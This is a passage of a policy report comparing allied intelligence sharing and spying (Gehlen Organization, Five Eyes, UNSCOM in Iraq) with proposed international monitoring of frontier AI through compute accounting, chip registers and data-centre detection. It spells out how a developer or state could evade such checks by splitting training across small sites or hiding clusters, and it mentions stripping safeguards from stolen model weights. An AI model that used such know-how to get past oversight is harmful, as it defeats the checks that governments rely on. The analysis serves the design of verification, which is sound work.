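His clearest case is the Gehlen Organization in West Germany. Reinhard Gehlen had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, and after the war he rebuilt his network under American supervision. The Americans badly needed what it knew about Soviet forces, but they suspected that Soviet spies had penetrated it and that former Nazis on its staff were open to blackmail. So the CIA attached its own people to every department, decided what intelligence it needed, and insisted on seeing all the reports and knowing who the staff were. In return, the United States paid for much of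 the work. The arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955, when the organisation became the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND.

Supervision produced valuable intelligence but did not solve the security problem. Heinz Felfe, who rose to lead the organisation's work against Soviet espionage, was a Soviet agent, and the West Germans did not arrest him until 1961. By the early 1950s, Walsh writes, the Americans had also stopped insisting on thorough checks for war criminals, and dozens of the staff had served in the Gestapo or the SD, the SS intelligence service.

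Walsh finds a milder hierarchy even between the United States and Britain. Americans worked in British listening stations, which gave them direct access to most of the raw intercepts, and Washington paid a much larger share of the costs of joint collection. He tested the theory on more cases, including South Vietnam and Colombia, in a later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*. Webb (2010), reviewing the book in the CIA's journal, finds the argument persuasive on the whole but objects that the richer country is not always in charge. If Washington badly needs information that only a few partners can supply, those partners have the stronger bargaining position.

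Other scholars give hierarchy less weight. Tuinier and colleagues consider one-sided control rare and note that the Dutch domestic security service took CIA money early in the Cold War yet sometimes flatly refused American requests. In their view, reputation, shared professional standards and a common identity explain more of the cooperation than most scholars assume. *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, a dissertation on military intelligence in the Second World War, found little support for Walsh's theory in Britain's relationship with either the United States or the Soviet Union. The evidence better fitted the idea that democracies recognise each other as such and cooperate more deeply. But Walsh developed his argument mainly from post-war cases, and wartime allies may accept risks that they would refuse in peacetime.

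In a hierarchy, the United States could insist on vetting foreign inspectors or placing American officers in a partner's safety institute, which could make it more willing to share secrets about developers. But most of the companies are American, so partners need to check on Washington at least as much as Washington needs to check on them, and the theory offers no way for a weaker state to supervise a stronger one.

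According to Walsh, the stronger state can reassure the weaker by letting each partner specialise, so that the stronger state comes to depend on its partner's work and would suffer if the arrangement broke down. US agencies might, for example, leave some kinds of testing entirely to Britain. Webb doubts that governments will specialise in this way, because an intelligence service has to guard against many threats and policymakers are unlikely to let it neglect some of them. The same doubt applies to AI testing, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

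### When governments cut each other off

The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain in the summer of 1946, five months after the two countries signed the UKUSA agreement. Congress had passed the McMahon Act, which created a category of "restricted data" on atomic weapons and barred the government from giving such data to other countries, with no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements that had promised Britain continued cooperation, but they had learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist.

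Britain built its own weapons and tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower wanted closer scientific cooperation with allies, and in 1958 Congress amended the law. Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and it is still in force. The amended law allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, and only Britain met that test. If an American government applied a similar test to AI, countries without strong testers or developers would be the last to receive information.

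New Zealand's case was less drastic. In February 1985 its government refused a visit by an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand and cut back the intelligence it supplied, and military relations took more than two decades to recover. But signals intelligence cooperation within the Five Eyes continued, because its members still wanted the coverage New Zealand provided in the South Pacific. New Zealand opened a new satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989.

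Ukraine had fewer other sources to rely on when the United States paused intelligence sharing with it in early March 2025, days after President Zelensky's public argument with Trump in the Oval Office. According to press reports, the United States also told allies not to pass on American material. France said it would keep supplying its own intelligence, which no American rule covered. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted its ceasefire proposal. The pause lasted about a week and seems to have worked as pressure, so a future administration may well try it again. A monitoring group whose members all relied on American reports could suddenly lose most of its information.

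Later that year, allies in turn restricted what they shared with the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about such sharing. They mentioned the politicisation of intelligence and possible human rights violations, but said that working relations remained good. In November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped passing on some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Britain had supplied it so that the US Coast Guard could stop the boats and arrest the crews. When the US military began destroying the boats and killing the people on board, British officials concluded that the strikes were probably illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters.

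If CNN's report was right, Britain's decision kept it out of the strikes but did not stop them, and the rest of the relationship remained intact. Britain objected to how the information would be used, so tighter American security would not have removed the objection. AI monitoring could run into the same problem. A government with evidence of a hidden data centre would want to know whether the recipient planned to send inspectors or launch a cyberattack. Before members share evidence, a monitoring agreement would have to state what they may do with it.

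In all these cases except the McMahon Act, governments withheld only some information or soon resumed sharing it. Allies often withhold information from each other, but usually selectively. An exchange of incident reports can still work if governments withhold some of them, but under a binding limit on training, withholding even one report could conceal a violation.

### The joint AI warning of June 2026

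On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes' cyber security agencies jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. Six officials from the five countries signed the warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which reads, "The timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies urged business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace outdated software, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for breaches. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) described the statement as a rare call to action.

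The agencies published only their conclusions and advice. They named no developer or model and gave no test results. Readers could not be sure what was months away. In *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, Stanciuc (2026) took the agencies to mean that models capable of serious cyber harm would soon be publicly available. The published text does not say this, and refers more loosely to models that will "exceed current industry expectations".

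A warning like this is comparatively easy for allies to agree on. Each agency can reach the conclusion from its own evidence and sign without revealing that evidence or its sources to the others. The advice is also sound even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. The wording had to suit all the signatories, which favours general statements. The agencies may have exchanged far more privately, but the statement doesn't prove that they did.

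Monitoring requires the details that the statement leaves out. An official who wants to act on a warning about a particular model needs to know which version the testers examined, whether its safeguards were on, how often the model succeeded and whether someone else can repeat the test. The head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre signed the statement four days after the Medicare breach, when not even OpenAI knew what had happened. The advice to reduce exposure was good for Services Australia, but it did not tell the agency that an intruder had already got in.

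Governments can be more specific in public when they want to be. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Some of the evidence for such accusations can come from the AI companies' own records of how customers use their models, which no intelligence service has to protect. The agencies also had a motive to publish, because the companies under attack needed the information to defend themselves.

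### Which AI information needs these rules

Most of the information a monitoring group needs does not start as a government secret. Under the executive order that governs classification in the United States, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. OpenAI's logs and Anthropic's training methods belong to the companies, which protect them with contracts and trade secret law and can show them to anyone unless another law, such as export control, forbids it.

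Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the US McMahon Act of 1946 and the law that replaced it, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if a private scientist works it out at home. No such law exists for AI. If Congress passed one for frontier models, American companies would need government permission to let Britain's AISI test them, and Britain could lose access to the models, as it lost access to American nuclear information in 1946.

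Incident reports don't need to be classified, as long as the recipients keep any vulnerability confidential until the owner has fixed it. Testers can usually publish results from public models, since other people can run similar tests. If a result is itself dangerous, such as a working method of attack or instructions for making a pathogen, testers can share the score and a description of the test, and give the full record only to those who need to repeat it. Model weights are as sensitive as almost any state secret, but partner governments don't need copies, so the rules for passing on intelligence hardly matter for weights.

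Some information about chips and data centres is openly available, and some is restricted. Anyone can buy satellite pictures or read a planning application, but an intercepted order for smuggled chips would carry the same restrictions as the hypothetical NSA report. Intelligence from a secret source inside a developer would be more sensitive still, especially if the developer belonged to an ally.

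Which governments can see information also depends on how it first reaches one of them. Suppose OpenAI reports an incident only to an American security agency. The agency writes its own report, perhaps adds something from an intercept, and marks it NOFORN. Partners now need American consent to read about an event that OpenAI could have described to them directly. If the company sends the same notice to several safety institutes at once, no government becomes the originator and none can stop the others from learning of it. Such parallel reporting is more important now that the US task force has told developers to report security incidents. The same applies to testing. In September, Washington wanted to examine new models before AISI did. If that became regular practice, Washington would have the first decision on what to classify.

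A secret training run is harder to monitor jointly, because the first sign of it may well come from a spy or an intercept. The service that holds this evidence can give inspectors an address and a reason to visit without sharing the evidence itself, much as governments have done with the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the inspectors find the chips running, they can report what they saw, and the original evidence can stay secret.

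## Spying between allies and the misuse of inspections

Inspectors who follow up another government's tip have to enter a building, and the host will worry about what else they might collect, even if they come from a friendly country. Allied intelligence services have eavesdropped on one another's leaders, broken into one another's telephone networks and sold one another rigged equipment. The governments kept working together in most of these cases. The consequences were much worse for the UN inspectorate in Iraq in the 1990s, because American intelligence used the inspectorate to spy.

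### How allies have spied on one another

In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, using documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, that American intelligence had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel told Washington that spying between allies "is not on", according to The Local's *Prosecutors drop probe into NSA spying on Germans, citing 'lack of evidence'* (2017). The White House said that it was not listening to her calls and would not in future, but never flatly denied having done so in the past (GBH, 2015). Germany's chief federal prosecutor closed his investigation in June 2015 because he could not prove the allegation to the standard of criminal law, according to DW's *Prosecutors close Merkel phone tap probe* (2015). No official inquiry has established what the NSA heard, though the White House's careful wording suggests that the story was largely true.

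Denmark may have helped the NSA. In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR, working with newsrooms in four other countries, described a secret internal report by Denmark's military intelligence service. According to DR's nine sources, the NSA had used its access to Danish internet cables to collect the messages and calls of politicians in neighbouring countries, including Merkel. Firstpost reported that it was unclear whether Denmark had authorised this. The Danish service's leaders received the internal report in 2015 and kept working with the NSA, according to Al Jazeera's *US spied on Merkel, EU officials through Danish cables*. Denmark's defence minister would not comment on DR's findings but called systematic eavesdropping on close allies unacceptable.

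Germany was spying on its partners too. In 2015 Germans learned that their foreign intelligence service, the BND, had helped the NSA eavesdrop using search terms supplied by the Americans, some of which targeted European officials and companies. The BND restricted the cooperation that spring and resumed it within about a year. In 2016 the German parliament's intelligence oversight panel found that the BND had also used its own search terms against EU and NATO partners, and parliament restricted the practice by law. That same year, a German court convicted a BND employee of selling documents to the CIA. The German government had told the CIA's station chief to leave the country over the affair in 2014.

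In 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, and made sure they could read messages encrypted on many of the machines. The customers included NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The BND left the partnership in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history.

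A Swiss parliamentary committee confirmed much of this. It found that Swiss intelligence had benefited from an "information collaboration" and had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020). The ministers then in office learned of the affair only in autumn 2019, Swissinfo reported. Many customers had presumably chosen a Swiss supplier because Switzerland was neutral. A monitoring body could make the same mistake if it trusted cameras or seals because they came from a neutral country.

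Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, hacked Belgacom, Belgium's largely state-owned telephone company, by infecting employees' computers and moving into the company's networks. The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* reports that the European Commission and the European Parliament were customers, but that Belgian prosecutors thought the main target was a subsidiary that carried mobile traffic for other countries. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed GCHQ's role in 2013. The Intercept (2018) reported that Belgacom had to replace thousands of computers, which cost several million euros.

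The prosecutors' report on the case is still unpublished. According to press accounts relayed in South China Morning Post's *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’*, the report blames the highest levels of the British government but finds too little evidence to prosecute anyone. GCHQ declined to comment, and nothing public suggests that Belgium broke off intelligence cooperation with Britain.

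Evidence on Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark that Trump wants to acquire, is thinner. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials under Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told agencies to collect more intelligence on the island. The topics included its independence movement and islanders' views on American companies extracting its resources, according to Opanasenko, in *WSJ*. Gabbard attacked the leak, WLS-AM reported, but her statement did not deny the order. What the agencies collected is unknown. Denmark's foreign minister said "we do not spy on friends", according to The Week's *Denmark to grill US envoy on Greenland spying report*, and summoned the acting head of the American embassy. Denmark announced no cut in intelligence cooperation, though its military intelligence service warned in December 2025 that the United States no longer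 ruled out using force even against allies.

### Why the inspectors in Iraq needed national intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to check everything except the nuclear programme, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to check. To press Iraq to comply, the Council banned all purchases of its oil, though from 1996 it allowed sales if the proceeds went into a UN account. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time and later led UNSCOM's successor, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that the Council had expected Iraq to declare everything quickly. Iraq declared no biological weapons programme and admitted to one only in 1995. Inspectors went from checking Iraq's statements to searching for what it had hidden.

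Inspectors looking for hidden things need to know where to look, and UNSCOM could not find that out alone. Blix observed in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that defectors go to governments, not inspectorates. The United States and France supplied satellite pictures, which the inspectors could not yet buy commercially.

UNSCOM depended on governments for almost everything else. It began without an approved budget, and national governments lent and paid nearly all its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, its successor. In a United Nations oral history, a former official recalls French gas masks, British computers, German helicopters and American laboratory equipment.

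This dependence gave the lending governments, above all the United States, many opportunities to misuse the inspections. Inspection teams of up to 100 people flew through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed beforehand and debriefed afterwards. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said that American team leaders had reported straight to Washington during a 1991 inspection until he stopped them.

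### Two American eavesdropping operations

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one of the operations because they had asked for it. Iraqi security units were moving weapons and documents out of the inspectors' way, and UNSCOM wanted to listen to the radio messages directing those units. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a senior inspector, persuaded Israel's Mossad to provide scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. The United States later installed equipment to intercept the messages.

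In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had helped with these intercepts. It had given UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts that concerned hidden weapons and kept other material for itself. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the material the Americans kept was valuable. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that this material helped the Americans choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

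UNSCOM's chairmen did not know about the other operation, which Gellman (1999) exposed in the *Washington Post* that March. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 sites with cameras. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas intercepted microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which aircraft and satellites could rarely pick up because the beams were narrow. The intercepts had almost nothing to do with banned weapons.

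One American official told Gellman that Washington had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for access to these signals. Officials had considered the damage that exposure would do to international arms control and judged discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad reported suspicious transmissions from the UN building, and Britain intercepted his message. GCHQ asked the NSA for an explanation in 1997 and got none.

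Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents about the operation, and American spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny his account. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that some inspectors had certainly also worked for intelligence services, though he did not know how often. Those services may not all have been American or British, since Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies.

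### What the spying cost UNSCOM

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. It stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring in October, months before either story appeared. UNSCOM's staff left in December. The revelations therefore did not end UNSCOM's access, but they made it much harder to restore. Butler, already criticized in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

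UNSCOM's inspections had worked even while a member state was misusing them. A UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim credited UNSCOM with accounting for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported and with supervising or certifying the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions (Amorim, 1999, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. While they were away, Iraq resumed work on banned missiles, according to UNMOVIC. Foreign governments also lost their best source of information on Iraq's weapons in the years before they decided whether to invade. The spying was only one cause of the inspectors' absence, since Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start and the Security Council was divided over sanctions.

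### How UNMOVIC tried to prevent a repetition

The new inspectorate, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its inspectors on UN contracts, and they owed their duty to the UN. Governments lent only a few specialists, such as medical staff. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, so it could buy most of its own equipment. Its inspectors travelled through Cyprus rather than the American base. The Mail & Guardian reported that its 270 staff came from 44 countries and that only 27 were American.

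Blix also restricted the handling of intelligence. One specialist received everything that governments supplied, and only he and Blix were allowed to see it. The government that supplied a tip decided whether inspectors could use it. UNMOVIC gave nothing in return. The Amorim panel had recommended that intelligence flow "one-way only", into the inspectorate. Blix promised to dismiss anyone he caught working for another agency.

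In practice the rule was looser. Inspectors had to explain what they were looking for so that governments knew what to send. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC probably also told its suppliers whether their tips had led to anything. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that a strict ban on sharing would harm inspections because inspectors who found a suspicious machine, for example, often needed to ask the country that had exported it who the buyer was. But inspectors can ask this without sharing everything else they have seen.

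The new staffing rules also made it harder to get experts. Governments had at first lent UNSCOM their best experts free of charge, but UNMOVIC had to recruit and train its own. People with practical experience of making biological weapons were scarce and came from very few countries.

No comparable spying scandal at UNMOVIC has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because its inspectors were in Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003. Governments also still spied on one another over Iraq despite the UN contracts. In January 2003 an NSA official asked GCHQ to help intercept the communications of Security Council delegations whose votes on the war were in doubt. Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator, leaked the request, and *The Observer* published it that March.

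### Whether allies who spy can still monitor together

Allies spy on each other, but this does not rule out joint monitoring. In most of these cases, the spies wanted to learn a partner government's plans or used a partner's networks to listen to someone else. The affairs caused anger, and Germany restricted cooperation for a time, but none of the governments stopped working together permanently. They had presumably expected some spying, and they still needed each other's help.

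Spying between allies affects joint monitoring only slightly. If the NSA wants to know how Britain will respond to a finding about OpenAI, it can try to intercept British officials' communications whether or not a joint inspectorate exists. The British may lose some bargaining power, but the finding is no less accurate. Spying can also make cheating harder, because a government has to hide a secret training run from its partners' intelligence services as well as from the inspectors.

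Stealing through the monitoring body does more damage than stealing by other means. The host has let the inspectors in for a stated purpose, and if they use their access for another, every later request for access looks like a trick. This also harms the other members, even if they knew nothing about it. In Iraq, the United States got the intercepts, but much of the damage fell on UNSCOM and all the governments that relied on it.

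A service may take this risk even when it harms the group, because its country bears only part of the damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the secrets are worth 10 points to the service, exposure would do 100 points of damage across all members, and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent. The expected damage is 20 points, twice what the secrets are worth. But if the spying country bears only a quarter of the damage, its expected loss is 5 points, and the operation looks worthwhile. To deter it, the group can reduce what an inspector can take, make exposure more likely, or make the spying country bear more of the damage.

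Iraq is an imperfect precedent for AI, because the UN imposed the UNSCOM inspections on a defeated country. The United States would be the strongest member of any likely monitoring group, and it could refuse to let inspectors it did not trust visit American developers. If a scheme covered China, Beijing could cite UNSCOM as a reason to keep American inspectors out of Chinese data centres.

### Why AI raises the stakes

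Model weights would be easier for an inspector to steal than the missiles UNSCOM inspectors counted in Iraq, because weights are a file. The weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a large model that anyone can download, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied a secret model of similar size would avoid the entire cost of training it. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but could remove its safeguards and make unlimited copies. The developer would still have the original, so it might not notice the theft for months, and it would have no way to get the copies back once it did.

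Training methods are harder to guard because an inspector can memorise them. An idea for making training more efficient may take only a few sentences to explain, and searching inspectors as they leave will not detect it. Even an inspector who does not intend to steal anything might go home to a job at a rival company, or advise a ministry that supports one, and he could not forget what he had learned.

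Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War as a member of the British team. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, but Britain had unknowingly sent a Soviet agent. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In joint monitoring, too, an inspector may be stealing for a country outside the group, so each partner depends on how well the others vet their people.

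Developers already run much of this risk by employing thousands of people from many countries, who often move to competitors. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. A dozen carefully vetted inspectors might add little to that risk.

An inspectorate that visits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would learn the secrets of all three, which few employees of any one company could do. Its files would attract capable intelligence services, much as the Belgian telecom company Belgacom attracted Britain's GCHQ because so much traffic passed through its network. Weak computer security at the inspectorate could therefore expose more secrets than a dishonest inspector could.

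### Safeguards

The most effective safeguard is to keep the most valuable secrets away from the inspectors. Inspectors don't need a copy of the weights, because they can test a model on the developer's machines. They can also count chips without learning how the company trains its models. Information barriers, which show inspectors only an agreed answer, may settle some of the remaining questions. A group that only exchanges incident reports needs few of these safeguards, because no inspectors visit the developer.

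Where inspectors do need sensitive material, each should see only what a particular question requires. No single person should work on the training methods of several developers. The inspectorate should keep as few records as it can, on systems that no member government supplies or maintains alone. The relay stations in Iraq are a good reason not to leave those systems to one government. The developer could provide the computers that inspectors use inside its building, but inspectors would then have to check that the information on them was accurate.

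Misuse is easier to notice if inspectors from different countries work in pairs and the developer records every file they open. The inspectorate should employ the inspectors directly, and for long enough that their careers do not depend on their home governments. It should bar them from joining a rival developer for a period after they leave. Recruitment would be difficult because many people who understand frontier training work for the companies they would inspect or own shares in them.

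UNMOVIC's one-way rule needs adapting, because partner governments join a monitoring group to get information. The inspectorate could send its agreed findings to all members at the same time, and give nothing extra in private to any of them, including a government that had supplied a tip. Urgent warnings would need an exception, so that the inspectorate could immediately tell a country that an AI agent had broken into its servers.

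Penalties can shift more of the damage onto a government that abuses the system. The members could agree beforehand that a country caught spying through the inspectorate loses its inspectors' places and its access to findings for some years. This penalty would be credible against Britain or Japan, but much less so against the United States, because a group that expelled the United States would probably lose access to most of the companies it was set up to monitor.

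## Measuring chips and data centres

Inspectors who count hardware have less opportunity to steal secrets than inspectors who read files. The hardware is also hard to overlook, because the chips that train a frontier model fill large buildings and can use as much electricity as a town. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most training it could have done, without seeing any of its code.

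In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this approach compute accounting. It aims to show that permitted activities explain all large-scale use of AI chips. They prefer to count chips because other inputs, such as electricity, have many more uses outside AI. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of advanced chips running for months, so the method would not affect most universities and small companies.

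### Checking a declared cluster against a limit

The calculation has four terms:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Operations per second is the chip's peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Chips often run below their peak speed because they have to wait for data or for one another.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations. American companies had to report runs above that size under an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. A developer declares a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that trained one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, and 40 per cent is a plausible utilisation for a large run. The total is then

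10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations,

about a third of the limit. Even at 100 per cent utilisation the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁵, which is still allowed. Inspectors who trust the chip count and the dates therefore don't need to know the utilisation, which the developer may want to keep secret.

The governments need to know which number format the chips used. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the ceiling would rise to 1.7 × 10²⁶ and the chip count alone would no longer prove compliance. Errors in the chip count matter just as much. If the developer actually had 30,000 chips, it would have passed the limit at 40 per cent utilisation.

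Over a whole year the same cluster could break the limit, so the developer would have to account for how its chips were used. The 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 69.4 million, so the developer must show that at least 18.2 million went to something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this kind of argument, which shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors could check the developer's account partly by re-running some of the declared work under confidentiality.

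All of this concerns chips that the developer has declared. Governments would also have to establish that it has no undeclared chips, and a developer that wanted to cheat would try to evade whichever check was weaker.

### Production, sales and registers

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Production records from a few factories would show how many new AI chips are made each year.

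To get these records, a monitoring group needs the consent of the manufacturers or their host governments, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Britain or Australia could not get them alone. Taiwan and South Korea would therefore be valuable members of a group that counted chips, even though they have little influence over how OpenAI tests its models. China also makes its own AI chips, and outsiders could not inspect those factories without Beijing's agreement.

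Sales records show who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, an American research group that used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a determined effort would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A single owner who had secretly gathered a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days. The missing chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers, but sales records alone can't confirm this.

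Any partner government can make an estimate like Epoch's without asking anyone. Customs records and sellers' order books would improve it, but each government holds or can demand only those in its own jurisdiction. A government may also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch had identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

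A register would list each chip with its owner and location. A government can require one for chips on its own territory, and a group of governments could merge theirs. Someone must then check that the chips are still at their registered locations. Inspectors can do this in person, or the chips can respond to signals from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Texas or Shenzhen, but not which building it is in.

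Remote checks spare the owner an inspection, but either the manufacturer has to build them in or the owner has to add hardware. They also rely on a secret key inside the chip to prove the chip's identity. Current chips could not protect that key from a well-resourced state, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's survey. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The United States could order Nvidia to add location checks to its chips, but it might then learn where its allies' chips were while the allies had to rely on Washington to tell them where American chips were.

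Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips and less on searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can split one training run across many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking could work for new chips, but they worry more about chips bought before tracking began, because governments would have to find these by looking for the buildings that house them.

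### Looking from outside

A partner government can look for data centres by satellite without anyone's consent. Commercial pictures show where a site is, how quickly it is growing and what cooling equipment it has, from which analysts can estimate its power. Infrared pictures can also show whether the equipment is giving off heat, a sign that the site is running. Neither kind shows what the chips are computing, and Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a supplement to stronger methods.

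Cooling equipment makes large sites easier to find. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers on the ground. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

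There are also far more small sites than large ones. The counts in the table below are Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's 2023 estimates for data centres of all kinds, as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten. The times are calculated from the formula above for H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100 chips | Power | Data centres above this power, worldwide | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
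|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | no estimate | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | no estimate | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 79 years | 289 days |

An analyst could examine pictures of every site above 10 MW, which would cover nearly all the sites that could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations on their own. If the limit were 10²⁴, a developer could exceed it within ten months using hardware that fits in a shipping container. Both limits are realistic options, since the strict limits in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

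The 10 MW boundary is less certain than it appears in the table. It comes from one open research project, whose image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state trying to hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips might succeed. Newer chips also do more computation per watt than the H100, which dates from 2022, so the same amount of compute fits into a smaller site each year.

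Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need permission to fly over the country, and they still show only the outside of the building.

Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which tend to use a steady amount of power day and night, while most shops and offices use much less after closing time. The records also help limit estimates of how many chips a site is running, since a 10 MW supply cannot run 100,000 H100s. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally steady demand. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Small data centres are also hard to pick out, because one that uses 0.1 MW is among millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

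A government can usually obtain these records for sites at home, either by law or from the utility, but it needs the host country's help for sites abroad. A company that builds its own power station may not appear in a utility's records, though the station is hard to hide from satellites.

### Counting chips on site

Inspectors need no new technology to count chips in person, and MIRI expects they could start almost immediately. They would compare the chips with the register, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to show whether any chips left the building. A visit gives them the first two terms of the formula, the number of chips and their type. It need not reveal anything about the models, though the network's layout may be commercially sensitive.

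Inspectors need the consent of the company and the host government for this. A partner government can act alone only at sites on its own territory, where it can require inspection by law. Such a law would cover few of the clusters that train American frontier models.

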